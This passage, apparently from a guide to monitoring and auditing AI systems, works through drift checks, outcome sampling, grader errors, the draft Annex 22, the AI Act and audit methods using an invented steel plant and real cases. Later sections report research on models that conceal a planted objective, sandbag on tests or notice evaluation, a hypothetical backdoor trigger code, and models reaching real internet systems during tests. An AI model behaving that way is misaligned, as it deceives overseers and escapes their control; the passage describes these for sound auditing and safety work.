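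The index can also miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose one batch in ten has warm oil and one in ten has a cool furnace, but only one in a hundred has both. If a new shift pattern makes the two always coincide, the dangerous combination becomes ten times as common, but both indexes are zero because neither share has changed. The tree ensemble would predict a higher risk for these batches, so a check on its outputs could reveal the problem.

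Monitoring only outputs can also miss a change. If the oil is 10 °C warmer and the furnace 20 °C hotter, the regression subtracts one point for the oil and adds one for the furnace, so the average prediction stays the same. But the plant would have hardly tested the model under these conditions, so it should monitor both inputs and outputs.

### A hospital model whose alerts doubled

A sepsis model sold by the US software company Epic shows what each kind of monitoring can find. The model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues reported in 2021 that the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% across 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 patients began to arrive in 2020. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

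The advantage of monitoring outputs is that people could notice the jump without knowing which patients really had sepsis. The jump didn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because some of the new patients were gravely ill.

The model had a worse problem before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all stays. A hospital that tracked only the alert rate could have seen a steady rate and overlooked the problem. The study covered one hospital system, and its results depend on its definition of sepsis, but it shows why a hospital should check a bought model against its own patients' outcomes.

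### Outcomes that arrive late

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the best check of performance, but lenders often have to wait a year for them. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 new customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. The lender expects five defaults within 12 months. If there are nine, the model may be wrong, but even with a correct model, nine or more would happen by chance about 6% of the time. A lender with few customers may need several years of results to detect a moderate error.

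In the invented example, the laboratory gets its results within hours, but it tests only about 20 releases a week. Suppose a change in the steel raises the share of soft batches among the releases to 3%. The laboratory then has a 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, chance of finding at least one in a given week. It needs five weeks for a 95% chance, and by then the plant will have released about 30 soft batches. If that is too many, the laboratory has to test more releases each week.

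### Outcomes that never arrive

Acting on a model's recommendations can make some outcomes impossible to observe. If the plant scraps held batches without testing them, nobody learns whether they were soft. The laboratory then has records only for released batches, and the model can look excellent even when it is causing the plant to scrap good steel.

The plant can correct this by testing a random sample of both groups. The estimate for each group is

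estimated soft batches = soft batches found ÷ share of the group tested

| Over one year | Releases | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | 9,700 | 300 |
| Share tested at random | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Batches tested | 970 | 60 |
| Soft batches found | 4 | 36 |
| Estimated soft batches | 40 | 180 |

If the plant looked only at the releases, it would find that 966 of 970 recommendations were right, or 99.6%. With both samples, it can estimate that the model caught 180 of 220 soft batches, or 82%, and that 120 of the scrapped batches were good. The 82% is rough because four soft batches in 970 could mean anywhere from about 11 to 100 soft releases in the year, so the model may have caught as few as 64% or as many as 94%.

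The sample has to be random, because the plant can't generalize from batches that supervisors picked out as worrying. The plant also needs the held batches it tested to refit the model. Without them, the new training data would contain almost nothing about the conditions that lead to a hold.

Monitoring is harder for a lender, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random share of the applicants just below its cut-off and accept the losses. This would be unwise for applicants who clearly can't afford the loan, since a default would hurt them too. The lender will therefore know least about the applicants it is most certain to refuse.

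### Explanations and overrides

The ensemble's explanation for an old batch should stay the same unless somebody changes the ensemble. To check this, the plant can store 50 past holds and recalculate their counterfactuals every month. If the earlier result was that the ensemble would have released batch 417 with the oil at 77 °C, and the new result is 79 °C, somebody has changed the model, the cut-off or the software around them.

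Shapley values need more care because they also depend on reference data. In the earlier example, the average risk was 2% and the prediction was 12%, so the values for oil and furnace added up to 10 points. If an engineer updates the reference data and the average rises to 4%, the values have to add up to 8 points, although the model still predicts 12%. The plant should keep the reference data fixed for this check.

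For new batches, a change in the explanations may reflect a change in the process. If warm oil was the main reason for 12 of 30 holds in April and 24 of 30 in July, the model may be working correctly, and the plant should repair the oil cooler.

Overrides are harder to interpret. Suppose supervisors overruled 8% of holds in January and 1% in June. The model may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped checking its recommendations. Laboratory tests of the overruled batches show whether the overrides were right, but not how many wrong recommendations the supervisors accepted. To find that out, the plant could hold a training session where supervisors review 20 old batches, five of them with a wrong recommendation, and count how many of the five they catch.

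The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S sensibly states that if a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. If that person approves everything, the manufacturer should treat this as a fault in the system and can't count the person's review as a safeguard.

### Monitoring a generative model

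The six checks also apply to the generative version, but the plant needs further checks because operators' notes don't fit neatly into four groups and the model's written reasons may be wrong even when its recommendation is right.

The plant can also use the past batches it keeps for testing a supplier's updates as a *fixed test set* and run the model on them on a schedule. With 100 batches and their notes, it could run each one ten times a month. The prompt, retrieved documents and settings have to stay the same, or the plant won't know what caused a change. Comparing the results batch by batch is more informative than comparing the total, because the total can stay the same when five batches improve and five get worse.

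A fixed test set gradually stops resembling the work. For example, it won't contain notes about a pump the plant installed last month. Rao and colleagues also mention models that could detect when someone was evaluating them, so good test results don't guarantee the same behaviour in use.

The plant should therefore also grade a random sample of real outputs. If a metallurgist reads 50 a week and 1% of all outputs misread a note, the sample will contain at least one such error in only 39% of weeks. Many companies use another language model as a grader because it can read every output.

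AI graders make mistakes of their own. Suppose that 2% of the outputs are bad, and that the grader flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It will flag 6.7% of all outputs, and nearly three-quarters of those flags will be false alarms. If people have measured both of the grader's error rates, the plant can correct for them:

share of bad outputs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

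This gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But if the supplier updates the grader and its false alarm rate rises to 8%, the share flagged becomes 9.6%. The plant, still using the old error rates, would calculate that 5.5% of the outputs were bad, although the monitored model hadn't changed. People should therefore regrade a sample every month, including outputs that the grader passed.

Graders can also respond to things unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better, then swapped their order. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, but swapping the order is an easy test for any grader that compares answers.

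### Why pinning a version isn't enough

*Pinning* means requesting one exact version of a model instead of the newest one. It prevents most silent replacements, and the plant should pin both the model and the grader. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the plant needs time to test the next one.

Answers can also get worse without a new model. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. According to the company's account that September, one fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. About 30% of the people using the programming tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

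Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Pinning wouldn't have helped a customer, because the model hadn't changed. Running the customer's own test set daily might have helped, though 100 cases can easily miss a fault that affects a small share of requests. Complaints were the better signal, so the plant should give supervisors an easy way to report odd recommendations and have someone read the reports.

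### Change control and the draft Annex 22

Many changes begin inside the plant, and change control exists so that somebody can assess them before they take effect. *Change Control for Computerised Systems* summarises the existing European rules for making medicines, under which a manufacturer assesses the effect of a change before final approval, has a responsible person approve the change, and checks afterwards whether it succeeded.

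The draft Annex 22, which covers only static, deterministic models in critical uses, applies this approach to AI in five clauses on operation:

- **10.1, change control:** The manufacturer documents any change to the model, the system, the process or the physical objects that the model uses as input, and evaluates whether to retest the model. It has to justify a decision not to.
- **10.2, configuration control:** It uses effective measures to detect unauthorised changes.
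- **10.3, performance:** It regularly monitors the model's performance measures, which could reveal, for instance, that the lighting for a camera has deteriorated.
- **10.4, inputs:** It regularly checks that the inputs are still within the model's intended use, and defines measures of drift.
- **10.5, human review:** If it tested the model less because a person makes the decision, it keeps records of that person's work. In critical cases, this may mean reviewing or testing every output.

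The first clause is the strongest because it covers the whole process. Suppose the invented plant replaces its oil thermometer with one that reads 1.5 °C higher, which lowers the regression's predictions by 0.15 points. An engineer could add 1.5 °C to the oil readings of 1,000 past batches and count how many recommendations change. If only two change, the plant could reasonably decide against a full retest and file the count as its justification.

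A larger change, such as a new model, should have a trial in which the new version makes recommendations that nobody acts on. The plant compares these recommendations with the old version's, tests the batches on which the two disagree, and keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

The draft doesn't specify how often to run the checks, what threshold to use for drift, or what a manufacturer must do when it finds drift. A manufacturer could calculate a stability index every month, file it and do nothing. The operation clauses also don't mention explanations, or outcomes that are missing because the factory destroyed the items it rejected.

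Clause 10.5 addresses a problem that has occurred in practice. In April 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a drug manufacturer a warning letter for using AI agents to write specifications, procedures and production records without adequate human review. Monitoring only the statistics of a model's outputs could easily miss this failure, because it lay in how people used those outputs.

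### Article 72 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release, in proportion to the risks and the kind of technology. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

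Customers hold much of the data. If the invented plant bought software that ranked its operators, the supplier might never learn that the rankings were wrong unless the plant passed on the operators' complaints. The contract should therefore specify which results the plant will report, and how soon.

The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 February 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* still shows. Since the July amendment, the Commission must instead issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for the listed high-risk uses begin. Banks and makers of certain regulated products may add the required elements to their existing monitoring plans if the protection is equivalent.

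According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, Article 72 began to apply on 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. But the requirements that these systems must keep meeting don't apply until August 2028. It isn't clear what a provider should measure compliance against until then, though it can already collect performance data.

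Monitoring often leads to changes in the system, and the Act treats some of them as a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that expects to refit its model every month should therefore describe the refits in that assessment, including how far the coefficients may move and which tests each new version must pass.

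## How is an AI system audited, and what can an audit show?

Under the monitoring plan for the invented steel line, plant employees do every check, and one of them is the model's developer. In an audit, people with no stake in the result do the checking. Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. Suppose the customer whose part from batch 431 cracked demands an audit in October.

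### Internal, external and regulatory audits

An early procedure for auditing AI came from inside the industry. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, described how a company could audit its own system before release, in five stages:

1. *Scoping:* the auditors compare the intended use with the company's stated principles and ask whom the system could harm.
2. *Mapping:* they identify the people involved, interview them and start a list of ways the system could fail.
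3. *Artifact collection:* they gather the documents, such as model cards and datasheets.
4. *Testing:* they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection:* they compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs, or advise against release.

The main advantage of auditing a system before anyone uses it is that the team can still redesign or abandon it. But Raji and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on hypothetical projects, so their paper doesn't show how many real faults it would catch.

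Internal auditors usually have the most access to a system but the least credibility. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who tend not to trust those results anyway. External auditors, who may be firms, researchers or journalists, see only what the company shows them or what is already public. They often audit a system after its release, when a fault may already have done harm.

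A regulator can demand access by law, but a regulatory audit doesn't always involve an outsider. Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes for checking a high-risk system under the AI Act, which are the provider's own internal control and assessment by a notified body. Most of the listed uses outside biometrics take the internal route. If the plant's ranking of its operators counted as high-risk, the system's supplier could therefore declare it compliant without an outside auditor.

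Banks further divide the internal work between expert reviewers and internal auditors. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about changes. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the experts' work.

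On the invented line, effective challenge would mean that a metallurgist discovers the tree ensemble ignores transfer time and gets the plant to add a separate rule. Internal audit would check that the metallurgist had the authority to insist and that the rule was added. This division of work avoids running the same tests twice, but an internal auditor who never reruns anything could approve a validation report that looks careful but contains wrong numbers. Repeating a handful of the tests would help guard against this with little extra work.

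### Criteria, scope and the choice of auditor

The customer and the plant agree on the criteria in writing before the auditor sees any results:

- Every furnace load has a log entry with the raw readings.
- The recorded model version reproduces the recorded prediction.
- Reruns confirm the reading named in the explanation for at least 95 of 100 holds.
- Supervisors catch at least four of five wrong recommendations in a test.

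Without agreed criteria, people can examine the same tool and disagree about whether it is fair. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with later arrests in Broward County. It found that, among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both statements were correct. When groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect tool generally can't meet both standards of fairness.

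The audit covers all 5,000 batches from 1 January to 30 June. It includes the regression, the cleaning program, the cut-off and the supervisors, because an audit of the regression alone would have found nothing wrong with batch 431.

The auditor can't be someone who built, sold or approved the model, and the fee shouldn't depend on the verdict. Who controls the text of the report also matters. In September, the evaluation group METR (2026) published an assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR worked unpaid, which removed one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

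The steel audit needs both a statistician and someone who knows heat treatment, because a statistician alone might not see why a model that ignores slow transfers is dangerous.

### What 59 clean decisions support

The auditor can't investigate 5,000 decisions by hand, so she draws 59 at random and finds no faults. If 5% of the decisions were faulty, the chance of drawing 59 sound ones would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. She can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 5%.

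A 5% limit still allows nearly 250 faulty decisions in the half-year. If she had found one fault among the 59 decisions, the limit would have risen to about 7.8%, and she would have needed 93 decisions with only one fault to get back to 5%. She has to choose the sample size beforehand, because an auditor who keeps drawing until the figures look good will pass too many bad systems.

A sample can look clean even when the data has a fault that matters. In the plant's training data, 310 of 9,400 batches had a filled-in oil temperature. At that rate, a random sample of 59 has a 14% chance of containing none. Sampling is useful when each check takes a person's time. She doesn't need it here, because the log marks every filled-in reading with a warning and a computer can count them all in a second.

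A random sample of 59 releases gives almost no assurance about rare but severe errors. If one release in 2,000 would put a dangerously soft part into a lifting hook, the sample has only a 3% chance of including one. The calculation also counts a late signature and a fatal defect as one fault each. To find severe errors, the auditor has to check batches where they are more likely, such as those with failed sensors or scores near the cut-off. Those batches can reveal a fault, but they can't show how common it is.

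The result also applies only to the process that produced the sample. If the plant replaced its cleaning program on 1 June, perhaps ten of the 59 decisions came from the new one. Ten faultless decisions are compatible with a fault rate of up to 26%. The sample also provides no direct evidence about October, when the audit takes place.

Holds need a separate sample because only 150 of the 5,000 batches were holds. A random sample of 59 decisions would include about two holds, and one in six such samples would include none.

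All of this assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list, so she first compares the log with the furnace controller's count of loads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an incomplete list can hide a serious case. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases of a model reaching real systems on the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, and staff discovered the omission only while assembling material for METR.

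Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no further incident as severe as the four. Staff had discovered the gap because they had to give material to an outsider, who had not yet examined any of it.

### Replaying a decision

For each sampled decision, the auditor runs the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the system and compares the new output with the original. What counts as a match depends on whether the system uses randomness to produce its output.

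| Version | What has to match | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The predicted hardness to within 0.05 points, and the recommendation | The log contains the wrong coefficients, inputs or cut-off |
| Tree ensemble | The same | The same, or a software library has changed |
| Generative version on the plant's own computers, with a fixed seed and repeatable software | Every word | The model, prompt, hardware or software has changed |
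| Generative version as an online service | The recommendation, in at least 90 of 100 reruns | The recommendation was unstable, or the supplier changed the service |

A single unexplained mismatch is a finding for the regression, but some mismatches are inevitable with the online service. If the model's true rate of recommending a hold for a batch is 93%, it will still recommend a hold in fewer than 90 of 100 reruns about 9% of the time. If all 59 sampled decisions were like this, about five would fail by chance, so the auditor also needs a limit on failures across the whole sample, such as ten. The test would also wrongly pass a batch with a true rate of 85% about one time in ten.

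A successful replay shows that the record is accurate, but not that the decision was correct. For example, replaying batch 431 reproduces the recorded value of 50.5 exactly, even though the steel was soft.

### Explanations, interviews and repairs

Next, the auditor picks 100 of the 150 held batches herself and tests their explanations with reruns. Before each rerun, she writes down what the explanation predicts, because a vague explanation is easy to match to any result afterwards.

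Interviews can uncover practices that leave no clear trace in the records. For example, the plant's procedure might require supervisors to phone maintenance whenever an oil reading is missing. In separate interviews with no manager present, three of the four supervisors tell the auditor that the warning about missing readings appears so often that they click past it. She checks the log and finds that they usually dismissed it within two seconds. Either piece of evidence alone would have been easy to explain away.

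Each finding in her report states the criterion, the evidence, the probable cause and the consequence. She also lists whatever the plant refused to show her. When gaps in the evidence are serious, financial auditors issue a *disclaimer of opinion*, in which they decline to give a verdict because they couldn't get enough evidence. An AI auditor who lacks the access to reach a conclusion should do the same instead of narrowing the question without saying so.

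The plant responds with a rule that blocks automatic release when a reading is missing. The auditor disconnects the thermometer during a test batch to check that the line blocks the release, because adding the rule to the written procedure doesn't prove that it works. Three months later, she searches the log for releases with filled-in readings. Rechecking the original 59 decisions wouldn't show whether the repair works, because they predate it.

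### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), classifies audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

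| Access | What the auditor can establish on the invented line | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Swapping the rack number changes 40 of 1,000 recommendations | Behaviour on inputs nobody tried, and whether the line runs the same model |
| Weights and code | None of the 300 trees uses transfer time, and the cleaning program fills gaps with the last good value | Why the developers built it this way, and what a language model's weights mean |
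| Documents and staff | Transfers over 11 seconds hardly appear in the training data, and supervisors ignore a warning | Whether the documents and recollections are true |

By reading the ensemble's trees, an auditor can settle a question in seconds for every possible batch, while queries could settle it only for the batches tried. The gain is less certain for a language model, because nobody can read its weights in that way, but white-box access still allows stronger tests. Auditors can compute which small changes to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, instead of guessing. They can also train a copy of the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

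Suppose someone had trained the generative version to release any batch whose notes contain a certain ten-digit code. An auditor who could only query the model would have to try about five billion codes on average to find it, while one with the training data might find it in an afternoon by searching the notes for unusual numbers.

Companies object that outside auditors who are given a model's weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without taking a copy, through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, as financial auditors do with confidential accounts. This answers most of the objection for a model used in a steel plant, but security during the audit would still matter a great deal for a frontier model, whose weights are worth billions.

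METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows, on a larger scale, the limits of auditing a model through queries. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests alone, because they included too few tasks that the model couldn't do.

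By September, the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came mainly from the company, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's own tests, which ran over ten business days, were supporting evidence. This gave METR a broader picture than queries could, but it also made METR rely more on what the company said about itself.

Auditors with wider access may still be unable to show readers the evidence for their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe roughly what was missing. Readers still can't check the reasoning, and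 have to decide how far to trust METR.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores from the software that rates answers during training, including by exploiting that software's flaws. For example, the model had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also learned to conceal this objective when asked about it.

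Four teams who didn't know a model's objective had three days to look for worrying behaviour in the model and its cause. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the features inside the network. The fourth team could only send queries to the model and did not identify it.

This result fits the argument from Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The training data also contained invented documents describing the scoring software's flaws, which made the search easier than it might be for an objective that arose by accident. The game included no harmless model, so it doesn't show how often auditors would find a harmful objective where none exists.

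In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another team couldn't reliably tell them apart from ordinary models. Tests based on behaviour alone missed models that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a correct demonstration brought back the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the ordinary models, so improvement didn't prove deception. Good access clearly helps auditors, but these experiments give little reason to think it makes them reliable against a model trained to deceive them.

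### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring algorithms since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

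If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still meet the audit requirement, although it may violate other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, uses no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover its tool.

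*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with these audits. It describes vague definitions of both the tools and the independent auditors, and difficulty getting the data from employers and software vendors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they help explain why there are so few reports.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The evidence from New York is therefore mostly about whether audits took place, with very little on whether the audited tools became fairer.

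### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's audits of its own models go into far more depth than New York requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is unlikely. The argument is structured rather like an assurance case, with eight claims, and the report lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, the models might have more covert abilities than the company believes, or notice more often that they are being tested.

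Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

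Reporting only that METR agrees that risk is low would therefore be accurate but omit the most important finding. If low risk depends on the models' limited ability, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also had little access for such an important question. They could test the report's reasoning and notice what it left out, but they couldn't confirm that its data were right.

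In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) had found an error of that kind in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. The company had surveyed staff about how they used its model and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR, which also had some non-public material, criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions too. It would probably have rejected the section's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and accepted it only because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

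When given high access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on one substantive point. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the risk from the July models was low, but the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The October review covered a different section, so comparing the two reviews doesn't isolate the effect of access.

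These reviews can expose bad arguments and wrong figures, but they don't show how often METR's own verdicts are correct, because nobody knows the true risk from Anthropic's models. In the planted-objective experiment, the researchers could check the teams' answers because they knew what the teams should have found.

### Do audits certify paperwork?

The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". The worry is that organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can easily check, such as policies, signatures and meeting minutes. The auditors then certify these, and the public assumes the certificate is about the product.

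AI checklists partly support this criticism. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human oversight under the AI Act, and all seven are controls rather than tests of behaviour. An auditor could tick every one on the invented line without learning that supervisors click past the warnings. Their robustness list is better, because five of its seven checks are tests.

One reply is that the paperwork makes the tests possible. Nobody could have found the cause of batch 431 without the raw readings in the log, which were kept only because this was required. Documents and procedures also give some evidence about next year's decisions, which no test can sample yet. If the plant has a working system for approving changes, that is some reason to expect that the next version will be tested properly.

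These are good reasons to audit the paperwork, but not to audit only the paperwork. For the steel line, the audit report could support each claim with at least one test of behaviour, on cases that the auditor chose. The claim "Supervisors oversee the model", for example, could be tested by counting how many of five wrong recommendations they caught. Where no test was possible, the report could say that the claim is based on documents alone.

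Another reply is that bad incentives cause much of the problem and can be changed. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and checked their work with random repeat measurements.

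These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants later cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a language model's reasoning. But the invented plant's customer could copy the whole arrangement by choosing the auditor itself, paying a fixed fee, and having a second laboratory retest a few of the batches.
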